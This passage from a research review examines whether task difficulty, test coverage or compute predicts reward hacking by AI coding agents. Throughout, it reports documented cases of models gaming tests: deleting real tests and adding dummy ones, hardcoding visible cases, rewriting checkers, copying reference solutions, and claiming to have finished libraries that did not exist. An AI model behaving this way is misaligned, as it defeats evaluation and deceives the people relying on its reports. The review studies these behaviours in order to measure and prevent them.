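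This could support the difficulty gap as a predictor, because a weaker agent faces a larger difficulty gap on the same task, but it could also be explained by weaker agents writing more bugs that thin tests miss. In an invented example, two agents build 20 features, and the visible tests check each feature alone. Both agents pass every visible test, but 5% of feature combinations fail in the strong agent's code and 40% fail in the weak agent's. Their scores on tests of the combinations are therefore 5 and 40 points below their visible test scores, even though neither agent gamed the tests.

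*Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes an attempt to teach models to game tests. It used about 750 coding problems, each with a secure checker and a weaker one that one of 26 exploits can fool. The researchers measured gaming during training as the difference between the rewards from the two checkers, but many of the apparent hacks were honest, buggy programs that passed because the weaker checker's tests covered too little.

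Qwen 3 4B, a small model, failed to find many of the exploits even after training on examples of hacking. It still did well on the inadequate test coverage exploit, because its honest programs tended to miss unusual cases. A less capable model can therefore appear to be better at cheating on that exploit.

Khalifa and colleagues likewise caution that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues' inspection of *SpecBench* programs supports this. Deliberate exploits like the hash table were rare. Missed edge cases and features that worked alone but not together were much more common, particularly among weaker models. Zhao and colleagues describe features failing together as a natural result of working on one feature-level test at a time, not as deliberate hacking, but their score gap still counts these failures.

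Stricter labels require evidence from the run itself. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) call a pass "unearned" if it doesn't reflect a real solution. They count it as a violation only if there is evidence that the agent knowingly used a specific way around the task, and that this affected the grade or was meant to. In one unearned pass, an agent wrote all seven of the requested tests but put them in the wrong file. The grader didn't detect the mistake, and nothing suggested that the agent was relying on that.

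People can also disagree about these labels. Two of the researchers independently sorted 39 runs into legitimate passes, violations and other unearned passes, and they agreed on 31.

*TestJack* measures how many passes depend on thin test coverage, whether or not the agent meant to game the tests. For each passing run, an auditing agent writes new tests for requirements that the program may violate, and keeps only those that the reference solution passes. A second agent then checks that the task description requires the behavior each test covers. Across five benchmarks, 1,545 of 4,487 passing runs (34.4%) failed at least one of these tests. Counting those runs as failures lowers the overall pass rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

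This figure includes both mistakes and gaming, because missing tests can let either pass. One program reversed a list correctly except when copying the list onto itself, a case the author probably overlooked. Another program looks like gaming. The official test for its task checked only that a compressed file was smaller than an earlier one. The agent's code cut a byte off the end of the file, with a comment about forcing it to be smaller, and left a file that nobody could decompress.

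### Measuring leaky tests in advance

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest to testing whether test coverage predicts gaming. The study used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and a separate set of about 105 generated tests per problem. Before any training, Zhang had a small language model write 16 solutions to each problem. Zhang defined a problem's "leakiness" as the share of solutions that failed the generated tests, out of those that passed the original ones.

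Zhang then trained the model on 250 of the problems, rewarding any program that passed the original tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests closely followed the leakiness measured before training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across 216 problems. On problems with measured leakiness above zero, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

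Task difficulty added almost nothing to leakiness as a predictor of false passes. The correlation between leakiness and false passes was 0.79 after controlling for difficulty. In a regression on both, the coefficient was 0.896 for leakiness and −0.049 for difficulty. For two other small models, the correlations between leakiness and false passes were 0.81 and 0.70.

These are strong results for predicting false passes, but the false passes don't seem to come from gaming. Their share stayed level from the first training steps. A search for signs of hacking found none, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the weak tests let through errors the model was making anyway. Some of the programs weren't wrong, since about 48% of the false passes in the first model's results were confirmed errors, and many of the others failed because the extra tests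 were faulty or used unusual inputs.

The method also makes a high correlation easier to reach. Zhang measured leakiness with the same model and extra tests that later defined a false pass, so the forecast partly predicts a quantity from an earlier sample of the same quantity. An agent that looks for weaknesses would find ones this measurement missed. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) found that the share of tasks whose tests accepted a wrong patch rose from 22.4% to 57.8% with a stronger attacking model. The models in Zhang's study had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger agents might learn to exploit the same weak tests.

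### What agents build when they can see the tests

An agent that can't see the tests has to guess which requirements it can safely leave out. If the tests check 75% of the requirements and the agent skips two at random, the chance that neither is tested is about 6%. An agent that knows which requirements the tests check can skip any of the others and always pass. Visible tests therefore give an agent feedback on the requirements they check and also reveal which requirements are untested.

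In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) varied agents' access to a fixed set of tests. They asked two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, to rebuild a web data table as a reusable library in a different framework. They explicitly requested reusable parts rather than one large demo. The 222 tests operated a demo page, so they could check how the table behaved but not whether the library produced that behavior.

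Some agents could run the tests as they worked and see each test's name and result, but not its code. The researchers then checked four parts of each library, including sorting and row selection, to see whether the demo used them.

| Access to the tests | Runs | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs where the demo bypassed part of the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 148–189 | 0 |
| Yes, with a warning not to treat them as the goal | 6 | 161–222 | 2 |
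| Yes, with a looser prompt | 6 | 221–222 | 5 |

Without the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries. With the tests, they usually reached a nearly perfect score, but in seven runs the demo contained its own copy of some of the behavior, and the matching part of the library was unused or missing. One GPT-5.5 run put everything in a single file of 1,758 lines and delivered no library. To confirm that the unused parts did nothing, the researchers disabled them and ran the tests again. In one run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed, while the same change to a library that its demo used broke 12 of the 29.

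If access made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 40 chance of all seven cases falling among the 12 runs with access. The only run with access that scored below 221 supports the same explanation, because its agent never ran the tests and built a genuine library that passed 161 of them.

Specification coverage was the same in all 18 runs, so it can't account for the difference between the conditions. But the tests never checked the requirement that agents dropped, which helps explain what went wrong. Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and a correct library would pass them all. It still seems to meet the broader definition of gaming, since the agents scored well with something the instructions had ruled out. One agent's plan to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" sounds deliberate, but agents also reported finished libraries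 that didn't exist, so they may not have noticed what they had left out.

*AgentSWE* (2026) gives clearer evidence that agents fit their work to visible examples. In its benchmark, coding agents build or improve other agents using a few visible cases and a written description of what the held-out cases will test. In 11 runs, the new agent scored at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the held-out ones. One of these new agents had its two visible cases hardcoded. In another part of the benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro added rules that recognized the visible task types by keyword. The score rose by 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell by 15.1 on the held-out ones.

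Agents may overfit to visible tests more often when they are struggling. *The Verification Horizon* found this overfitting in 30% of the training runs it reviewed from one model. Those runs solved 51.6% of their tasks, compared with 60.0% for all runs. Harder tasks could explain both the overfitting and the failures, or the overfitting could have caused failures.

### Checks the agent cannot run

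*Reward Hacking Benchmark* also links tasks into chains of up to seven steps, where each step uses the output of earlier ones. Gaming was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five, and stayed level or fell slightly at six and seven. In the first four steps, agents can check most of their own work, for example by counting records. At the fifth step, the grader for the first time uses data or limits that the agent can't test against. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* attributes the jump to shortcuts becoming more tempting when the agent has to submit work without checking it.

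If this is right, the total number of grader checks, including hidden ones, would predict gaming poorly, since gaming rose at a step with additional hidden checks. A better predictor would be how much of the required behavior the agent can check for itself. That would also fit *SpecBench*, where the agent can test each feature but not combinations of features.

But the evidence for the jump is weak. Each of the 13 models attempted only five chains of each length, so the average gaming rate of 8.1% at length five means that about five of 65 chains were gamed. A five-step chain also takes more work than a four-step one. Comparing the fifth step with the fourth as separate tasks would remove the difference in length, though the fifth step might still be harder.

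In the benchmark's test of defenses, four changes together cut the gaming rate from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while task success stayed about the same (83.2% before, 82.8% after). The table shows the gaming rate with each change on its own.

| Change | Gaming rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes in intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Removal of unneeded files, such as cached answers | 4.1% |
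| Strict output format, with the grader and its files protected | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Only step verification clearly checks more of the required work. The others mostly make it harder to access an answer, to alter the grader, or to exploit the way the grader reads files. A forecaster who counted only the behaviors that the tests check would miss most of this improvement.

The steady success rate also suggests that many agents could have solved the tasks they gamed. But the benchmark grades correctness separately from gaming, so the rate may have held steady because many of the original shortcuts produced wrong answers and never counted as successes.

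### Room to game and the choice to game

The probability of gaming is the probability that a usable shortcut exists multiplied by the probability that the agent takes it. Low specification coverage makes a usable shortcut more likely to exist, because more incomplete programs will pass the tests. But coverage matters only for shortcuts that produce incomplete programs. An agent that copies the official fix can pass any number of tests, because the fix is correct.

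Test coverage has a serious limitation as a predictor of gaming on current benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, Luo and colleagues confirmed violations on 71 of the 104 tasks they compared for GPT-5.6 Sol and 36 of 49 for Claude Fable 5. Most violations came from finding the reference solution, often in the repository's history, and doubling the number of tests would not have changed those passes. GPT-6 Astra had no violations on 96 tasks from the same benchmark with the same coverage. Differences in access to the repository's history or the internet may explain some of that drop.

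The evidence that coverage affects the second probability is much weaker. The best evidence comes from the dashboard experiment, in which DeepSeek v4 Pro stopped altering the charts after a message said that the automated test was running again. But that was only one agent, and the same message didn't stop it in another run.

No published study appears to compare measured line coverage, branch coverage or mutation score with how often agents choose to game. On present evidence, specification coverage predicts where wrong programs will pass, but gives little indication of whether an agent will write one deliberately. It is still useful for correcting a published pass rate, because false passes need to be removed whatever their cause. Forecasting gaming would also require information about the agent's propensity to game and the availability of other shortcuts, such as exposed answers.

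To measure how often agents choose to skip untested requirements, an experimenter could remove the tests for a few random requirements and show the remaining tests to only half of the agents. Suppose agents leave out 10% of the untested requirements when they can't see the tests and 25% when they can. Honest oversights should be about equally common in both groups, so the extra 15 percentage points would come from seeing the tests. Some of that increase might come from agents neglecting requirements that give them no feedback, so the experimenter could check the logs for how often agents knew a requirement was untested and skipped it anyway. Repeating the experiment on easy and hard tasks would show whether agents take more advantage of missing tests as the difficulty gap grows.

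## Compute as a predictor

Researchers who link compute to gaming measure at least four different quantities. One is the amount of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns to repeat whatever scored well. The others are the reasoning effort allowed in a run, the number of search steps in which an agent can revise its program, and how much work an honest solution takes relative to a shortcut.

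| Quantity | What it varies with | What a forecaster can know before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The agent | Often only whether the model had any |
| Reasoning effort | The setting chosen for the run | The setting, but not how many tokens the agent will use |
| Search steps | The run | The maximum number |
| Relative cost of honest work | The task and, to some extent, the agent | An estimate from earlier runs |

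An agent's training is the same in all its runs, so it can't help an auditor choose which runs to read. It could still help predict how often a new agent will game tests.

### Reinforcement learning during training

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and pretraining data. After pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 learned mostly from example answers, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. On the standard tasks, V3 gamed the tests in 0.6% of its runs (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The difference was similar in all four kinds of task, from 0.4% against 12.1% on data pipelines to 0.7% against 15.8% on speeding up programs.

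The difficulty gap can't explain why R1-Zero games tests so much more than V3. V3 succeeded on 77.8% of the tasks and R1-Zero on 81.2%, so if the tasks were equally difficult, R1-Zero would be about 0.2 units more able. Based on the gap, we would expect slightly less gaming from R1-Zero, but its log-odds of gaming are 3.3 higher than V3's.

This difference can't be attributed to a measured amount of compute, because the two models differ in everything that happened after pretraining, including the examples they saw and the behavior that earned a reward. Comparisons within other companies have the same problem. OpenAI's rates rise from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, which had much more of its training in reasoning. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed 3.9% of the standard tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 gamed none. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* suggests that reinforcement learning was only one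 part of a broader training process for Sonnet 4.5, which would explain its lower rate by the type of training rather than the amount.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of open models, each consisting of a model and a version of it with further training in reasoning. The version with further training always gamed more, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The increase from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 was 56%, which would raise a rate of 10% to 15.6%. The 23-fold increase in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* is also measured from V3, but on different tasks and with R1-Zero instead of R1. The size of the effect clearly doesn't carry over from one comparison to the other.

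The training recipes also differ between the pairs. All four included reinforcement learning on math and coding problems with automatic checks, and some added rewards from a model that judges answers on a wider range of tasks. The pair with the smallest increase, two versions of OLMo 3, started from a model already trained on reasoning written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. That model may have acquired some of their behaviors before its own reinforcement learning began.

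Gaming rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Coding problems were common in the training data, so the models may have practiced similar shortcuts during training. Part of the increase reflects ability, because some of the earlier models made too little progress on the data-entry task to be able to game it.

Comparing OLMo 3 with OLMo 3.1 on the logic puzzles about trains comes closest to varying only the amount of reinforcement learning. According to Helff and colleagues, OLMo 3.1 had the same training setup but more training. OLMo 3 gamed none of the 1,000 puzzles and OLMo 3.1 gamed 13. The extra training didn't make the model better at the puzzles, since both versions solved 11% of the medium tier and 2% of the hard tier, and OLMo 3.1 solved fewer of the easier ones. So gaming increased without any sign that the difficulty gap had changed. However, 13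 cases from one pair of models is weak evidence, and 1.3% is a low rate.

More training doesn't lead to gaming if the reward leaves nothing to exploit. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on these puzzles for about 500 steps each. One copy earned its rewards from a weak checker that accepts a list of eastbound trains, and the other from a strict checker that renames the trains first. With the weak checker, the model's reward began to exceed its true performance at around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale by the end. With the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero. Both runs used the same amount of compute, so compute alone could not have predicted the difference in gaming.

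*Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports a similar contrast on arithmetic puzzles where the model can edit its own checker. A model trained only on the checker's output soon stopped doing the arithmetic and rewrote the checker instead. Another method also rewarded the model for producing answers that a second model couldn't tell apart from demonstrations. A model trained this way was nearly as accurate as one trained on the true result and gamed the checker very little, although 10% of the demonstrations were gamed.

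The timing of gaming within a training run might be more informative than the total amount of training. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments on the same puzzles, models began to cheat at about the time their true performance leveled off or dropped. Models may turn to shortcuts when they stop getting better at solving the puzzles, as the difficulty gap would suggest. But the cheating could also have caused the leveling off, because once a model earns full reward by editing the checker, learning arithmetic can't increase its reward.

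### Training scores that rise without better answers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, followed this kind of divergence in training that uses no tests. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric listing what a good answer should contain, and a language model decided which items the answer had met. One version of the training used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same.

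A panel of three stronger models served as the reference. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited rubric items that all three models rejected.

| Subject | Training judge | Newly credited items that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
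| Science | Strong | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The rising shares don't by themselves prove that the model was learning to exploit the judge. If the judge wrongly credits 40 new items in every period while new correct credits fall from 60 to 20, the share of wrong credits rises from 40% to 67%. But a separate medical benchmark suggests that training with the weak judge eventually harmed the model's medical performance. The model's benchmark score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training score kept rising. With the strong judge, the benchmark score was still improving at the last checkpoint.

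Larger models had the same problem. With the weak medical judge, versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Even the strong judge had limits, because judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubrics mostly didn't penalize the loss of accuracy and concision.

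Researchers measured this sort of over-optimization in the early 2020s, in chatbots trained on a learned model of human preferences. Their curves are useful as history, but they don't show how often agents game tests.

### Reasoning effort in a single run

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that more reasoning could reduce gaming if models game on impulse, because they would have time to reconsider, but should increase it if gaming takes planning. They compared low and high reasoning settings for six models. For the two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, these settings were 2,480 and 16,000 reasoning tokens.

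All six models gamed tests more at the high effort setting. If each model were equally likely to go either way, this would happen about once in 64 times. However, the effect was weak, and the error bars overlapped for three of the six models. OpenAI's models showed the largest increases.

The averages also have many exceptions. Every model gamed less with more reasoning in at least one setting. In one setting, the agent is short of its sales quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording an invalid sale. With more reasoning, the Claude models recorded the invalid sale less often, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more often.

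Surprisingly, Claude models gamed tests most often, or tied for most often, with reasoning switched off. Their gaming rates fell when they went from no reasoning to a little, then rose when they went from a little to a lot. A forecast that added a fixed amount to the gaming rate for each extra thousand reasoning tokens would wrongly predict a rise between no reasoning and a little.

The effect is much stronger on the train puzzles in one model, GPT-5 Mini. Helff and colleagues ran it on the same 1,000 puzzles at three levels of effort. The last column, calculated from their counts, covers only the medium and hard tiers.

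| Effort | Tokens used | Medium tier solved | Hard tier solved | Puzzles gamed | Gaming rate among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 million | 26% | 8% | 0 | 0% |
| Medium | 4.9 million | 50% | 23% | 32 | 10% |
| High | 13.1 million | 74% | 44% | 83 | 40% |

The model became much better at the puzzles and gamed far more of the ones it still couldn't solve. Helff and colleagues suggest that extra compute widens the search for strategies, including ones that exploit the checker. Extra effort may also increase gaming by helping the model detect its own failures. At low effort, it may submit a wrong rule without detecting the error, whereas at high effort it checks the rule, finds that it fails and falls back on a list.

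The full-sized GPT-5 is a useful contrast. It solved 77% of the medium tier and 50% of the hard tier, slightly more than GPT-5 Mini at high effort, but gamed only four puzzles. A larger model and a longer run can thus buy about the same accuracy with very different amounts of gaming, so it makes little sense to add both into one total for compute. (The two models may also have had different training.)

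Effort seems to matter less for needless edits, a related failure that isn't gaming. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked agents to fix bugs that didn't exist, so the right response was to change nothing. GPT-5.4 Mini left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at the lowest effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the prompt had a larger effect. This is a reason not to assume that more thinking generally makes agents behave better or worse.

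### More search steps

Zhao and colleagues found in *SpecBench* that giving an agent more steps did not eliminate the difference between its visible and held-out scores. They used an outer program that repeatedly asks the agent to improve its code. The differences for Codex and Claude Code started fairly small and grew after later steps, and the worst tenth of runs often got worse as the search went on.

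Some of this growth would occur even without gaming. Early in a run, an agent might pass 20% of the visible tests and 10% of the held-out ones. If it later passes 100% and 60%, the difference has grown from 10 points to 40, although the program is far better. The result does show that extra steps don't close the gap, but not that agents became more inclined to game as they went on.

Search can also select programs that game the tests. The search that produced the hash table in place of a C compiler had already found a real compiler, which was 7,900 lines long and passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The hash table passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the held-out ones. The search kept the hash table because it compared programs only by their scores on the visible tests.

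Generating more candidate programs and keeping the one with the best visible score raises the chance of returning a gamed program, even when the agent's propensity to game is constant. Suppose 2% of the programs an agent writes are gamed, and a gamed program always scores higher on the visible tests than an honest one. A search that picks the best of 10 independent programs will return a gamed one 18% of the time. With 50 programs, it will do so 64% of the time.

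The choice of search method affects the gap between visible and held-out scores, but its effect varies too much between agents to forecast the gap for a new one. Zhao and colleagues compared three methods. AIDE branches from the best program so far, Autoresearch refines one program and keeps the best version, and Linear refines one program and returns the last version. If selection were the main cause of the gap, the methods that keep the highest-scoring program should produce the largest gaps. Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch, as expected if selection were the main cause. But the open-source agent OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE, and Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 points with all three methods.

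More steps also give an agent more chances to find a shortcut, but only if it looks for one. In Roth and colleagues' repeated Wordle games, three models often found the planted solution only after several games, while Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 never opened it.

### When a shortcut costs less than honest work

Of the four quantities, only the compute needed for honest work relative to a shortcut can differ between two tasks when the agent and settings stay the same. It is also the closest match to the argument that agents choose whichever way of passing looks better.

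*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of measurements. The benchmark has 20 very long programming tasks, such as rewriting Kubernetes, a system for managing servers, in another language. The 1,300 runs used an average of 27.2 million tokens each. Attempts to game the tests used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task.

Those ratios probably overstate how much less work the attempts took. The models wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens. Most of the rest were the run's history, which the scaffold sent back to the model at every step, so a run's token count grows faster than its number of steps. If each step added the same amount of text and the scaffold always resent everything, a run with half as many steps would use about a quarter of the tokens. Under those assumptions, the attempts took between 22% and 67% as many steps as honest runs.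 Scaffolds often shorten the history, which would make the correction smaller.

Desai and colleagues had a language model judge every run. An attempt is any action that looks like the start of an exploit, such as reading a solution file. A submitted exploit is code in the final program that deliberately bypasses the tests.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempt | Runs with a submitted exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
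| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 28.5% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 27.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 16% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 10% | 9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100 | 4% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 9% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 5% | 0.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 1% | 0% |

Every model faced the same 20 tasks, so an easy shortcut was not enough to make most of them game. The two Claude models began to explore shortcuts fairly often but almost never submitted one. The benchmark's defenses caught all 132 submitted exploits, so none earned any reward. If agents weigh their options, they must have a poor idea of how likely a shortcut is to work.

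In one run on the Kubernetes task, Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have turned to gaming the tests because of the amount of work the task required. The reference solution has about 216,000 lines. After some 25 steps, the model concluded that completing the task honestly was infeasible, and it then wrote code to wipe the real tests and add 3,005 dummy ones, just above the 3,000 passes required. Gemini 3.5 Flash's run on a WebAssembly interpreter fits this explanation less well, because the model did a great deal of honest work before planning, at step 1,505, to recognize the test cases that its program was supposed to reject.

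Token counts from finished runs are also a poor basis for a forecast because gaming changes them. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens in a scaffold called Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in Codex. In a detailed review of failed runs, gaming accounted for 57% of its failures in Terminus 2 and 24% in Codex. Runs may have been short because the agent gamed the task and stopped, and the scaffolds differ in many other ways, so these figures don't establish that agents game more when they have less compute.

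*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) varied how much calculation the shortcut required. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with the answer in the prompt, written either as a number the model could copy or as arithmetic that took one, two or three steps to work out (for example, 3 × 3 + 3 for 12). When the model could copy the answer, it reached nearly full reward within a few training steps. Each added step of arithmetic slowed learning, but the model ended close to full reward in all four versions.

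So a harder shortcut delayed the gaming but didn't prevent it, at least when the shortcut was still much easier than the problem. The relationship between the shortcut's difficulty and gaming would look strong early in this training but almost disappear by the end. Wang and colleagues didn't test a shortcut as hard as the problem itself, which is the point where the model should stop preferring the shortcut if the argument is right.

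They also found that the length of a model's written reasoning is a bad measure of how much work it did. During training, reasoning length changed in similar ways in models that gamed and models that didn't, because a gaming model can write out a plausible solution that leads to an answer it already has. They instead cut the reasoning off at different points and make the model answer immediately. A model that can earn the reward after a small part of its reasoning probably used a shortcut. This method needs the finished reasoning, so it can detect gaming but can't predict it.

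A forecaster would have to estimate the compute needed for both the honest solution and the shortcut before the run. Human completion times or earlier honest runs could provide the first estimate, and runs by agents instructed to cheat could provide the second. The compute needed for the honest solution will largely reflect the task's difficulty, so most of the information this ratio could add to the difficulty gap is about the shortcut.

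### How compute changes the difficulty gap

Compute is hard to compare with the difficulty gap because it usually raises an agent's ability, which narrows the gap. One way to separate the effects is to add a term for compute, C, to the earlier model:

log-odds of gaming = α + k(β − θ) + mC.

Here m is the change in the log-odds of gaming from one more unit of compute when the agent's ability stays the same. If that unit also raises ability by g, the total change is m − kg. With k = 0.6, g = 0.5 and m = 0.3, the two effects cancel. A researcher who only compared gaming rates at two levels of compute would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that compute was irrelevant.

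As a rough example, going from medium to high effort raised GPT-5 Mini's ability on the train puzzles by about one unit, assuming the puzzles within each tier were equally difficult. Its gaming rate rose from 3.2% to 8.3%, an increase of about 1.0 in the log-odds. If k were 0.6, the gain in ability alone should have lowered the log-odds by about 0.6, so the direct effect of the extra effort would have to be about 1.6. This value of k is only an assumption, but any positive value makes the direct effect larger than the observed increase.

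The gain in ability, g, varies widely between tasks. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents try to improve the algorithms that train other models. Raising their reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest roughly doubled the average score, from 0.094 to 0.196, and multiplied the typical cost of a task by 20. The agents improved mostly because they changed the learning algorithm itself more often, in 64% of submissions instead of 8%. *Parthenon Law* (2026) found that more effort did not always help on ten legal tasks. GPT-5.5 did better at high effort than at medium but worse at the highest setting, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better at medium than at low or high.

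High token use can be a sign of failure, because an agent that is stuck keeps using tokens. When Desai and colleagues ranked the runs on each task by token use, the fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the fifth that used the most.

The simplest solution is to treat each effort setting as a separate agent and estimate its ability from its own runs. The difficulty gap then already includes compute's effect on ability, so C has to account only for compute's other effects. Using GPT-5 Mini's ability at medium effort to forecast a run at high effort would overestimate the gap by about one unit.

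Gamed passes would still inflate these separate estimates. For GPT-5 Mini at high effort, counting them would put its ability on the hard puzzles about one unit too high.

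## Testing the three predictors against each other

No published study appears to have scored all three predictors on the same runs. The nearest evidence comes from forecasts of how models learn to game tests during training. These forecasts don't use an item response model, but the researchers compared several predictors and recorded some of their predictions in advance.

### Forecasts of gaming during training

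Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on math problems and had a second model judge its answers. Such judges sometimes accept nonsense, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. Before each training run, the researchers measured how often the model produced each of 14 such patterns and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied the two rates to get the pattern's exposure, the share of answers on which it would earn a reward. A pattern that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 2.4%.

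The model learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest judge acceptance rate in only 6. In the 24 runs used for the main comparison, exposure separated exploited patterns from the rest with an AUC of 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the judge's acceptance rate and 0.847 for the model's own tendency, each used alone. The model exploited only 9 of the 336 patterns in those runs, so the differences in AUC depend on few cases. But Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions for ten further runs before training, and nine were right.

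The judge's acceptance rate measures opportunity and the model's tendency measures propensity, so a forecast probably needs both. The result also supports adding them on the log-odds scale. When gaming is rare, its log-odds are close to the logarithm of its probability, so adding on this scale is roughly the same as multiplying probabilities.

Difficulty mattered too, since the model exploited patterns only when it trained on problems it rarely solved. The training method may explain this, because it scales each reward by how unusual it is among eight answers to the same problem. An accepted trick therefore counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems, where most other answers failed. This scaling doesn't apply when an agent is taking a test. The researchers also had to plant the patterns in the model's earlier training data, because it almost never produced them on its own.

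Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, predicted the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts at programming problems involve gaming. They fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to forecast that step for a model with 4 billion parameters in eight new training setups. The predicted median step was off by 11.3% on average. Training five times with each new setup, and using those runs to predict others with the same setup, gave an error of 23.5%, because the timing can vary considerably between runs with identical setups.

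How often a model gamed before training did not determine how soon gaming took over. With the same starting model, the timing changed with the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and the order of the problems. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made gaming worse. Training compute does not reflect the learning rate or the order of the problems, so directly estimating each agent's propensity to game is safer than inferring it from compute.

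### What each predictor leaves out

The table includes the agent's past gaming rate, because it is the baseline that the three predictors have to improve on.

| Predictor | What a forecaster must know before the run | What it varies with | What it can't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty gap | How this agent does on other tasks and how other agents do on this one, without gaming | Agent and task | Why equally able agents game at different rates |
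| Coverage | The required behavior and what the tests check | Task | Why agents facing the same tests differ, or why an agent copies a correct solution |
| Training compute | The amount and kind of training, which developers often don't publish | Agent | Which tasks the agent games |
| Compute allowed in the run | The limit on tokens or steps | Settings of the run | Why agents with the same limit differ |
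| Past gaming rate | Audited runs by the same agent | Agent | Which tasks the agent games |

The overall results of *Reward Hacking Benchmark* show why ability alone fails to predict gaming. The 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, appear here in order of success.

| Model | Success rate | Gaming rate among all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% |
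| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.0% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% |

If the tasks were all equally difficult, Opus 4.5 would be only 0.06 units more able than o3. Even if Opus 4.5's true gaming rate were 1.3%, the top of its 95% interval, its log-odds of gaming would be 2.3 below o3's. For ability to explain this gap, each extra unit of ability would have to lower the log-odds by about 40. DeepSeek-V3, which is about 0.7 units less able than o3, would then game practically every run, but it gamed only 0.6% of them.

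Gamed runs that counted as successes may have inflated o3's success rate. In the worst case, o3 succeeded in every run it gamed and would have failed all of them without gaming, so its success rate without gaming would be 76.1%. That is about the same as the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gamed less than 1% of its runs. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between success rate and gaming rate is 0.06.

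Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, found a similarly weak connection in more recent models. They gave 17 models one attempt at each of 38 research tasks, with no instructions for or against gaming. The rank correlation between gaming and a general capability index was 0.11. The correlation with SWE-bench Pro scores was −0.41. It was negative, as the difficulty gap predicts, but with so few models it would have to reach about −0.5 to be statistically significant.

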